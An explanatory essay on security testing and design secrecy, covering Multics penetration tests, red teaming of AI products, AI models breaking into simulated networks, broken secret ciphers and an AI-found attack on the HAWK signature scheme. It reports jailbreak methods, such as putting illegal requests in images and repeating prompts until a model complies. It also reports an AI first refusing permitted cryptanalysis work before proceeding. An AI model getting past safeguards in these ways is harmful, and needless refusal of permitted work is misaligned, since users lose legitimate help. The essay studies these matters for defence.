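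The clinic can roughly gauge a team's ability by planting a few flaws and counting how many the team reports, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. It can also hire two teams and compare their lists. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, of which the teams have found 16. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws.

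Karger and Schell built another trap door that opened only when somebody supplied the right password, so that nobody would trigger it by accident. A tester who tries the system's normal functions has almost no chance of finding a flaw like that.

A company may also claim more than a test can support. Honeywell announced in a press release that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that they had all been fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" its security. Karger and Schell say the statement was false. Even fixing every flaw they reported would not have shown that Multics had no others.

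### Repair and redesign

An old complaint is that testers and programmers can find and repair flaws forever without making a system much safer. In February 1974, Saltzer (1974) sent colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered reported flaws that MIT had not yet fixed. Karger and Schell concluded that "restructuring is essential". They wanted Multics rebuilt around a *security kernel*, a core that enforces the access rules and is simple enough to verify. Without it, they thought, repairs and added controls could make Multics safe enough only for a fairly trustworthy environment.

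Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues defended testing on practical grounds in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*. They described it as cost-effective while designers worked on new ideas such as the security kernel, and stressed how much their own team had learned from breaking into a major operating system. Owners of existing computers had to protect them in the meantime, and the wait could be long. In August 1976, the Air Force ordered a project to build a security kernel for Multics to stop work.

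One finding can also expose a whole class of flaws. Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could hide a trap door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler could then insert trap doors into the operating system and into new versions of itself, and reading the operating system's source code would not reveal them. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix. In response to this kind of danger, the US government's security standard required developers seeking its highest grade to build new versions of their systems with a compiler kept under strict control.

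Buffer overflows show how much redesign can achieve. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold, and an attacker may be able to use the excess to take control. Karger and Schell found essentially none in the published history of Multics. The system's main programming language required a maximum length for every string of text and cut off anything longer, and the hardware prevented data from being run as a program. Programmers who used C had to avoid the mistake themselves each time, and buffer overflows were still one of the most common ways to break into a computer in 2002.

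The complaint therefore seems fair when the only result of a test is a list of patches. But the attack on Multics was meant to persuade Honeywell to do more, and it worked to some extent. Honeywell added stricter access controls and shipped them to every customer, and in 1985 the improved system earned one of the higher grades under the government's standard. The clinic made a similar change on a small scale when it replaced the checks on separate pages with one check on every request.

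### Red teaming AI products

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team describes each operation by the system attacked, the person imitated, the methods used, the weakness and the resulting harm. It usually starts with the harm and works backwards to ways of causing it, much as Schneier does in his attack trees.

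Some of the people the team imitates are not attackers. In one operation, testers talked to a chatbot as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they gave an image generator descriptions such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without stating a gender, sent each description 50 times and counted the men and women in the pictures. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident. These tests are useful, but they involve no adversary, so they stretch the meaning of red teaming.

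Where there was an adversary, simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Researchers can calculate an input that will make a model misbehave, but they usually need access to the model's internals, which most commercial products don't give. Microsoft's testers often did well by writing their own prompts and combining weaknesses in different parts of a product. One such operation obtained private user data. In another, a model that usually refused typed illegal requests often complied when the request was in a picture.

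The testers also found ordinary software flaws. One AI service for processing video relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers removed the known flaw by updating the component. They also isolated the component from the network, which should limit the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet.

Some tests went well. Microsoft had given its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but the team found that the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

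Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from *benchmarking*, which means giving models a fixed set of questions and comparing their scores. A benchmark makes models easy to compare but measures only the harms its designers had in mind. A red team can discover new ones, though this takes far more human work. Microsoft reduces the work with PyRIT, a free program that generates attacks and scores the answers. It can also repeat an attack many times, which matters because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. A red team still needs specialists to judge answers about subjects such as medicine.

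This is Microsoft's account of its own work. It offers eight lessons and five case studies, but doesn't say how many flaws the team found or how many the product teams fixed. It is better evidence about the kinds of flaws AI products have than about how safe Microsoft's products are.

The last of the eight lessons is that the work will never be complete, so defenders should try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and hope that engineers will bring prompt injection under control, as they largely have with buffer overflows. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because Multics had mostly avoided buffer overflows by the early 1970s and the rest of the industry took decades to catch up.

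Others have doubted whether AI red teaming is a single practice. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases from industry and the research literature. They found it unclear what the term meant, what part it should play in regulation and how it related to red teaming in computer security. They thought it could be valuable as a broad idea, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that look protective but don't protect much. A developer could claim to have red-teamed a model whether it paid contractors to type rude questions for an afternoon or gave specialists three months with the model.

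Feffer and Sinha drew up a list of questions to guide future exercises. A year later, Bullwinkel and colleagues offered their way of describing operations as a step towards a common standard, but they still considered standardisation an open question and warned that such schemes are often too restrictive. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the practice for focusing too narrowly on flaws in models. For example, a team that tested only the model would have missed Microsoft's outdated video component. At a minimum, a developer could publish the same kinds of details that the clinic had to decide before its exercise, such as the goal and the starting access, along with the time and money the team spent.

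### Automated attackers

AI systems can also carry out the attacks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests them on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a test of only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of showing no success.

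The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results from a harder range with no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

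| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which suggests that its success rate on this network is at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

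The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but in effect started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

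The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it. The exercise therefore tested whether the attackers could reach the goal but not whether staff would notice them, and fifteen hours of experiments might well attract attention. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The costs cover only the use of the model, and a criminal would also have to obtain a model without safeguards or get past the safeguards.

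GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show how little a failed attack proves. Before the Astra runs, experts had reviewed the institute's network, there was no known route through it, and Sol never found one. The Astra models then got through it every time. The institute acknowledges that even Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. A clean report on a real network could go out of date just as quickly when a better attacker becomes available, even if the network hasn't changed.

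Defenders can use the same models. If a test costs a few hundred dollars, a company could repeat it after every major change to its network, but it would still have to pay people to fix what the model found. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, and monitors how they use it.

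## Kerckhoffs's principle: why the key should be the only secret

Attackers study locks, bank cards and radios much as the Astra models studied the simulated network. A designer therefore has to decide which secrets will still protect the system after an attacker has worked out everything else. Cryptographers have had an answer since 1883, when armies were learning to send orders by telegraph.

### Six rules for an army's cipher

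Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La Cryptographie militaire* that year in a French military journal. France had lost a war against Prussia twelve years before, and commanders now sent orders along wires that an enemy could tap. Kerckhoffs pointed out that a few people exchanging letters for a short time need one sort of cipher, and that all the commanders of an army, writing to one another for years, need another. He set six requirements for the army's cipher, which Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, translates along these lines:

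1. The enemy must be unable to decipher it in practice, even if it is not mathematically unbreakable.
2. It "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble".
3. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it easily.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

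Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" in the second rule to mean the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, and he treated the key separately. He added that even with loyal clerks, a system that had to stay secret was in danger if too many people held it, because any battle in which one of them took part might expose it.

Gantmann and Akhawe write in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that, according to Kerckhoffs, everybody accepted the last three rules but disagreed about the first three. Computers have since made the last three largely irrelevant, while the first three have lasted. Gantmann and Akhawe think engineers remember the second rule but forget the part of the third about changing the key. Nobody expects a soldier to memorise a modern key, but the second rule is of little use unless the key's owner can change it.

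Kerckhoffs spent much of the article breaking the ciphers of his day, with worked examples and some sarcasm about the generals who had recommended them. He argued that officers would stop blundering with ciphers only after they had learned to break them.

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later put the second rule more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and thought it realistic in the long run because someone would eventually discover how the system worked.

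Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that the enemy has the design, but it doesn't require them to publish it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed the rule without publishing when it created Skipjack, a cipher for government encryption chips, which it kept secret until 1998. Cryptographers then soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but no useful attack on the full cipher. Skipjack had apparently satisfied Kerckhoffs's rule all along, but nobody outside the agency could check this while the design was secret. Publication lets strangers look for flaws, and an organisation that doesn't publish has to rely on its own staff to find them. Most makers of locks and travel cards employ far fewer cryptographers than the NSA.

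### What makes a good secret

Petitcolas generalizes from the second and third rules that every secret in a system is a place where the system may break, so a designer should use few secrets and make them easy to replace. A good secret is also hard to guess and known to few people, and losing it does limited damage.

Suppose a company is about to sell a million electronic door locks. It could invent a cipher and rely on keeping it secret, or use a published cipher and give each lock its own random 128-bit key.

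The key is hard to guess, and the company can calculate how hard. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tries a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, which is several hundred million times the age of the universe. With a good cipher, the attacker also can't tell when a guess is close, since one with 127 correct bits fails like any other. Nobody can calculate how hard a secret design is to guess. Designers tend to build from familiar parts, and an attacker who buys one of the locks can learn something from every experiment.

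Engineers, chip makers, testers and contractors also need to see the design. If 200 people know it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, by carelessness or for money, it stays secret for the year with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A leak becomes more likely than not after about four months. If each person were a tenth as likely to leak it, the design would have the same 13% chance of staying secret for ten years, which is not long for a door lock. This calculation assumes that people leak independently, which isn't quite true, but it shows how each added contractor raises the risk. A lock's key, by contrast, can stay inside one chip without anyone ever seeing it.

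A company can replace a leaked key by generating another random number and loading it into the lock. If the design leaks and proves weak, engineers have to invent a new one, and if the old one is built into the hardware, somebody has to visit a million doors. At $50 a door, that costs $50 million, and each lock stays weak until the visit.

If a million locks depend on a secret design, one leak of that design exposes them all, whereas a leaked key exposes only one lock as long as the company gives every lock a different key. If the company saves money by using the same key in all of them, an attacker who extracts the key from his own lock can open everybody else's, so relying on that key is as bad as relying on a secret design.

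Secrets other than keys can meet these standards fairly well. A bank's rules for spotting suspicious payments may be known to only a dozen people, and the bank can change them overnight. The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make it work, meet the standards less well because training a replacement is expensive.

### DVDs, travel cards and police radios

Film studios wanted copy protection before they would release films on DVD. From 1996 the discs used the Content Scramble System (CSS), and manufacturers could see its cipher only if they promised to keep it secret. Makers of players received player keys from a set of about 400. Each disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of its own disc key, one for each player key, so every licensed player could unlock one of them. In principle, player keys were replaceable, because if one leaked, the studios could leave the copy for that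 key off future discs.

In 1999 programmers took apart a software player from a company called Xing, which had hidden its key badly. That October Jon Lech Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a program that made unscrambled copies of films from discs. With the cipher now public, another programmer, Frank Stevenson, showed within weeks how weak it was. Its 40-bit key was already too short, since it allows only about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possibilities. But the structure of the cipher let him recover a disc key in about 34 million (2²⁵) steps, without a player key. Dropping Xing's key from new discs therefore achieved nothing. The studios never changed the cipher, because doing so would have made everyone's player useless.

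A better cipher would not have solved the whole problem, because anyone who owns a player also has a copy of its key. The scheme that later protected Blu-ray discs had published specifications and used AES, a public cipher. People extracted its keys too, but its administrators could withdraw a leaked key and issue another without changing the cipher.

Philips introduced the Mifare Classic, a contactless card, in 1994. Hundreds of millions of people came to use it to open office doors or pay fares, for example with London's Oyster card. Its maker, by then called NXP, kept the cipher secret. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hackers' conference in Berlin how they had polished a chip down layer by layer, photographed each layer through a microscope and read much of the cipher off the circuits. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the full design by studying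 the messages between cards and readers.

The card had a 48-bit key and picked its "random" numbers from only 65,536 values, in an order that depended on how long the card had been switched on. After one or two exchanges with a genuine reader, the Nijmegen group could recover a key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. An attacker could then clone the card, or spend its balance and restore it. In July 2008, a Dutch court refused NXP's request to stop the group from publishing. No software update could fix a cipher built into a chip, so operators had to issue new cards and in some places install new readers. Over the next two years or so, Transport for London switched new Oyster cards to a chip with published encryption.

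TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s, carries the conversations of police forces, soldiers and railway staff in many countries. The European standards body ETSI gave its encryption algorithms only to companies that signed a secrecy agreement. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, obtained a Motorola radio, used flaws in its software to extract the algorithms, and announced its findings in July 2023. One algorithm, TEA1, shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits, so a home computer could find the shortened key in minutes. Midnight Blue also found a flaw in the way radios get the time from a base station, which endangered networks regardless of the algorithm they used.

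Midnight Blue called the shortened key a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export controls had determined the algorithm's strength. Either way, a power company that chose TEA1 could read all the public parts of the standard and still believe that it had an 80-bit key. An eavesdropper who knew about the shortened key had 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) times less work to do.

New firmware could fix the timing flaw but not the weakness of TEA1. Its users had to switch to a different algorithm or add a layer of encryption before the radio's own. In August 2025 the same researchers reported on one of these extra layers, which they had extracted from a Sepura radio. It used AES with a 128-bit key, but one variant reduced the key's real strength to 56 bits. The weakness was in the unpublished design around AES, not in AES itself. By then ETSI had published the older algorithms, which it had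 previously kept secret.

Key length alone would have sunk several of these systems, as the time needed to try every key makes clear.

| Cipher | Effective key length | Time to try every key at a trillion a second |
|---|---|---|
| TETRA's TEA1, as built | 32 bits | 0.004 seconds |
| CSS | 40 bits | 1.1 seconds |
| Mifare Classic | 48 bits | under 5 minutes |
| TETRA's weakened extra layer | 56 bits | 20 hours |
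| TETRA's TEA1, as its users supposed | 80 bits | 38,000 years |
| AES with its shortest key | 128 bits | about 10¹⁹ years |

A published cipher with a 40-bit key would have been broken too, but somebody would probably have objected to the short key before manufacturing began. Secrecy also hid flaws unrelated to key length, such as the Mifare card's flawed random numbers.

CSS stayed secret for about three years, the Mifare cipher for thirteen and TETRA's for more than twenty-five, so people who sign secrecy agreements may be more reliable than the 1% in the example suggests. However, these figures only measure how long it took the public to find out. An intelligence agency that broke TETRA in 2005 would have had good reason to keep the break secret. Three famous failures also can't show how often secrecy fails, because there is nothing to report when a design stays secret.

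### The contest that chose AES

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took the opposite course when it needed a new standard cipher. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit one, on condition that they published the full design and explained their choices. NIST accepted fifteen entries the next year, and the contestants tried to break one another's ciphers. Cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher, MAGENTA, at the same conference where it was presented. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and the following year chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

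The losing designs had flaws as well, but finding them cost some embarrassment and no money. Nobody had put MAGENTA in a travel card.

AES has held up well since. A 2011 attack on the full 128-bit version takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is still too much to be practical. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering (July 2026) that the deployed cipher had so far withstood every significant attempt to break it, including a lot of unpublished testing by the NSA.

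### HAWK

NIST has run similar contests for ciphers and signatures that should resist quantum computers. A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message and anyone check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2023, NIST received 50 proposals for additional signature schemes. It accepted 40 and later sent 14 to a second round. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (May 2026) lists the nine remaining schemes, including HAWK, the only one based on lattices.

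A lattice is a regular grid of points. HAWK starts with a plain square grid in hundreds of dimensions and disguises it. The public key describes the disguised grid, and the secret key lets its holder recover the original. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that the scheme's security rested on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways.

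By June 2026 an AI model had found an easier way to do so. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview developed the attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the crucial idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

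*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the technical details. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, the disguised grid has 1,024 dimensions. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker uses the public key to compute a smaller lattice with 512 dimensions. This works because of a symmetry in the number system behind HAWK, which flips the sign of its basic number. Straznickas and Weis knew of no earlier attack of this family that had used any such symmetry except complex conjugation.
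2. The attacker finds the shortest vectors of the smaller lattice, meaning the grid points nearest to its centre. There are 514 of them, and finding them requires searches in 257 dimensions. The best previous method with a proof needed 513.
3. A simple test for odd and even numbers picks out two of the 514, which differ only in sign. Either one reveals a hidden symmetry of the original grid, and a method that other researchers had already published turns that symmetry into a working secret key.

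The work grows exponentially with the dimension of the search, so halving the dimension removes much of the security. Straznickas and Weis measure this work in elementary computing steps.

| Version | Earlier estimate | Upper bound with the new attack | Their estimate of the likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Anthropic summarized the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which fits the last column better than the middle one. Both versions remain impractical to break. But the team recovered complete keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, in a few hours on one server. The attack reduced the expected work for HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

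Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and published it on 28 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the size of HAWK's parameters would have restored its security, but its attraction was its efficiency, and the larger version could not have competed. The designers lost several years' work, but no customer had to replace anything because nobody had deployed HAWK.

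### What two years of review were worth

HAWK is still an awkward example for people who favour open designs. By Anthropic's count, experts had examined it over two rounds and two years and approved it. If an AI system can find in 60 hours what they missed, their approval seems to have been weak evidence of security. Publishing the design also gave the model everything it needed.

The experts had supplied most of the attack. In 2024, Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original assumptions, and the designers amended it. In *HAWK* (May 2025), van Gent and Pulles proved that anyone who found one more symmetry of a suitable kind could halve the scheme's security in bits. They knew of no such symmetry and concluded that HAWK was unaffected, but their method became the third step of the new attack. Ludo Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, so a member of the team had publicly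 described the missing piece needed to break the scheme fourteen months before it was withdrawn.

Other people were close too. On 30 July, Mureau and Pellet-Mary presented an attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK* that reached the key differently. It was weaker than Anthropic's because it required searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512 instead of 257. They also mentioned a third attack, by Hengyi Luo, that performed about as well as theirs. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attempts had come very close, and Daniël van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing.

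The step is easier to call modest in hindsight, and HAWK's designers have some interest in saying that the flaw would soon have been found anyway. Less than three months before Anthropic published the attack, NIST judged in its second-round report that the known techniques did not appear to apply to the kind of numbers HAWK used. Green is more critical of his own field. He thinks the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of existing tools, and this worries him because AI is good at that kind of work.

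So open review had produced the parts of the attack, but people had been slow to put them together. Two years of review is only as good as the reviewers' skill and effort, and the same is true of a clean report from a red team. Green argues that too few people have ever studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including the old ones, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. NIST had given a similar warning about HAWK, whose "relatively novel security assumptions" it wanted researchers to understand better. In 2022, an attack that took about an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached a late stage of an earlier NIST contest. Quanta Magazine (2022) explained that cryptographers can't guarantee that a system is secure, and that they gain confidence in it only as time passes and more people fail to break it.

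AES has had far more of that time, and Anthropic tried the same model on it for a similar sum. Claude at first refused to work on the problem, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After some blunt encouragement, it made the best attack on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten between 200 and 800 times faster. The result doesn't affect the full cipher, and even against the reduced version the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under one key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

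The contrast suggests that 25 years of open attack are a much better test than two, but age isn't the only difference. Green points out that designers of ciphers like AES deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. A signature scheme needs tidy mathematics because the signer must be able to do easily what is hard for everyone else, and an attacker may be able to exploit that tidiness. HAWK's lattice was especially tidy, and Ducas says his team went one step too far in pushing for the greatest efficiency.

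Hiding the design would not have removed the flaw. It is also barely possible for a signature scheme, because every device that checks signatures has to contain the method. If HAWK's designers had managed to hide it, van Gent's co-author would have been one of very few people looking for the missing symmetry. The discovery might then have come after banks and browsers had adopted the scheme, which would have made the repair more like Mifare's.

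A harder problem is that open review protects users only if people who will report a flaw find it before people who won't, and cheap automated search helps both. Anthropic reported the flaw it found in HAWK, but someone else with a comparable model and $100,000 could have found it and kept quiet until the world had adopted HAWK. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, had encouraged researchers to keep attacking the candidates. NIST could also pay for such attacks itself. At the price of the HAWK result, running one against each of the nine third-round candidates would have cost about $900,000, far less than replacing a signature scheme after the internet has come to depend on it.

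## Whether hiding a design helps attackers or defenders more

Whether secrecy usually helps defenders depends on how much it slows attackers, and how much it slows the people who would have found the flaws first and reported them. The failures of the secret ciphers in DVDs, travel cards and police radios can't show which effect is usually larger.

### What secrecy adds

*Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, is one of the better defences of obscurity. Its author had helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s, partly through a textbook on Unix, and he thought people had come to misuse it. He argues that secrecy can make attacks both harder to carry out and easier to notice, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system works has to probe it, and a well-instrumented system can detect the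 probing. He adds that most software contains undiscovered flaws, which do little harm until somebody finds them.

Secrecy can also divert attackers who don't care which system they break into. Suppose the clinic's website runs on a popular program that prints its name and version at the foot of every page. When criminals learn of a flaw in that version, they can search the web for that line and attack every site that shows it. A commenter under the CERIAS essay described such attacks and advised site owners to delete the line. Deleting it takes a minute and may spare the clinic during the patch gap, before it has installed the fix. It won't stop someone who specifically wants this clinic's records, since he can try the exploit without knowing the version.

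Simson Garfinkel, who co-wrote the textbook, commented that secrecy often limits an attacker to crashing a program instead of taking it over remotely. An attacker can crash a program he knows little about by sending it junk data, but to take control he usually needs to know what the program was doing when it failed.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) agree that attackers may find a well-built system harder to break if its owner doesn't explain how it works. They object to relying on secrecy, and to its side effects.

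### What secrecy costs

The main side effect of hiding a design is that its flaws last longer. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding flaws makes them less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Honest people are less likely to find a hidden flaw, and an owner who thinks nobody knows about it has less reason to pay for a fix.

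Schneier made a similar case after the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators in June 2004 to keep reports of telephone outages secret, for fear of helping terrorists choose targets. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004), he recalled that customers used to buy software thinking it was safe, while the companies that made it denied its flaws and didn't bother to fix them until researchers began to publish them routinely.

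Ross Anderson, who had studied the British cash machine fraud with Needham, saw vendors do this. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he recalls giving one vendor time to repair a flaw before he published it. The vendor spent all that time arguing about which department was to blame. Other vendors told their customers that the attacks he had published were unimportant, so the customers did nothing.

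He also describes the special processors that banks use to protect PINs. For about twenty years few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them, although some of the manuals were online. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective. The flaws came to light all at once, when banks already depended on the machines, though obscurity may have protected the banks until then.

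### Anderson's equivalence argument

If secrecy slows both attackers and defenders, it matters which it slows more. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that secrecy slows them equally under a standard model of software reliability.

In this model, testers try inputs at random and fix each flaw as soon as they find it. Each flaw i has a discovery rate, Eᵢ, and the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt), so testers find the easy flaws before the hard ones. In a large program with many flaws of differing difficulty, the failure rate after t hours is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was initially. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours will run for about another 10,000 hours before it next fails.

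Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find, with λ = 5. If the testers had the source for their 10,000 hours but the attacker doesn't, he needs about 50,000 hours to find a flaw. But if the testers didn't have the source either, their 10,000 hours were only as effective as 2,000 hours with it, so they left more of the easy flaws behind. An attacker with the source would find a flaw in 2,000 hours. Without it he takes five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again, so λ cancels out.

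Anderson argued that even if a company gives the source only to its own testers, the work of outsiders who try the product before its release will soon outweigh theirs. Fifty insiders working 2,000 hours each put in 100,000 hours. Even if each of those hours is worth 100 hours of outside testing, 30,000 outsiders can match the total in about 333 hours each.

His formula also gives a break-even point. If insiders with the source test for A hours and outsiders test for B hours, the time an attacker needs is proportional to A + B when the source is public and λA + B when it is hidden, because hiding it slows both the attacker and the outside testers. Hiding the source helps if B stays the same, though not by much if B is far larger than λA. Publishing is better only if it attracts more than (λ − 1)A extra hours of outside testing. With λ at 5 and A at 100,000 hours, that means 400,000 hours,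 or 200 people working full time for a year. A widely used operating system might attract that much testing, but the clinic's booking program almost certainly won't.

The argument assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people discover them at random, and that the owner fixes them immediately. Anderson never thought real systems met these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics which shows that, under ideal conditions, all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. In practice, small differences in auction rules earned some governments a great deal from mobile phone licences and others very little. Such theorems help people see which conditions to check.

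Some departures from the ideal favour open systems. Programmers may write more carefully if they expect strangers to read their code, which would lower K. Users of open software may also be more willing to report problems and more likely to know how.

Other departures from Anderson's model favour closed systems. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, attackers can quickly read through open code to see where it applies, but may need to build special tools to test a closed program. Finding flaws sooner in open code helps them if repairs are slow, and they often are. IBM used to fix a flaw in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported it. Volunteers also tend to work on whatever annoys them, so they may neglect a dull component, such as the software for a smartcard reader, that a hostile government would study closely. Hostile outsiders are often much better at finding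 flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor, and Anderson thought Windows might attract more of them than Linux. Their attacks count as extra testing in his model, because the owner fixes every flaw immediately. Hostility can also rise suddenly. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system.

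Even if openness helps attackers and defenders equally, attackers may still have the advantage. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one of them and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will fix about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only 0.1%. Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, used this sort of model to argue that if flaws are that numerous and unrelated, fixing one hardly makes the program safer, while publishing the fix makes every machine without it easy to attack. Defenders can do better where flaws are related, as with buffer overflows, because one redesign removes many of them.

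### When attackers get only a few tries

In Anderson's model, random testers can try as many inputs as they like, but many attackers in the physical world can't. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and encryption policy in the Clinton White House, thought this explained why soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) contrasted the programmers' slogan with the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships". He sorted cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Programmers are thinking of cases where it mostly helps defenders, and soldiers of cases where it mostly helps attackers. Disclosure can also help both sides a great deal, or do little for either.

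In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first burglar, but it won't catch him again if he gets out, or his friends if he tells them about it. Secrecy is therefore most useful when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and don't talk to one another. The owner can keep some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times, so that burglars can't rely on what they learned before. A hidden camera keeps its advantage for longer, because a burglar can walk past it many times without learning that it's there.

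Software on general sale meets none of the three conditions. Suppose there are twelve ways to tamper with a program, and the designer has set traps on eleven of them that permanently freeze it. Someone with a single copy who picks at random has a one-in-twelve chance of success. Someone who can get more copies will succeed after ruining five or six on average, and can then post the answer online so that nobody else has to ruin any. Video game players similarly publish each game's secrets within days of its release.

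Aitel (2004), a professional finder of software flaws, criticized this example on the Full Disclosure mailing list. He pointed out that one copy is enough, because an attacker who controls the computer can restore the program to its original state after each failure. Swire answered that an attacker doesn't always have the program, for instance when it runs on somebody else's machine. Aitel agreed that web applications were different but considered them one of very few exceptions. That exception is now large, because much of the software people use runs on its maker's servers, where the maker can count and limit an outsider's attempts and close the outsider's account.

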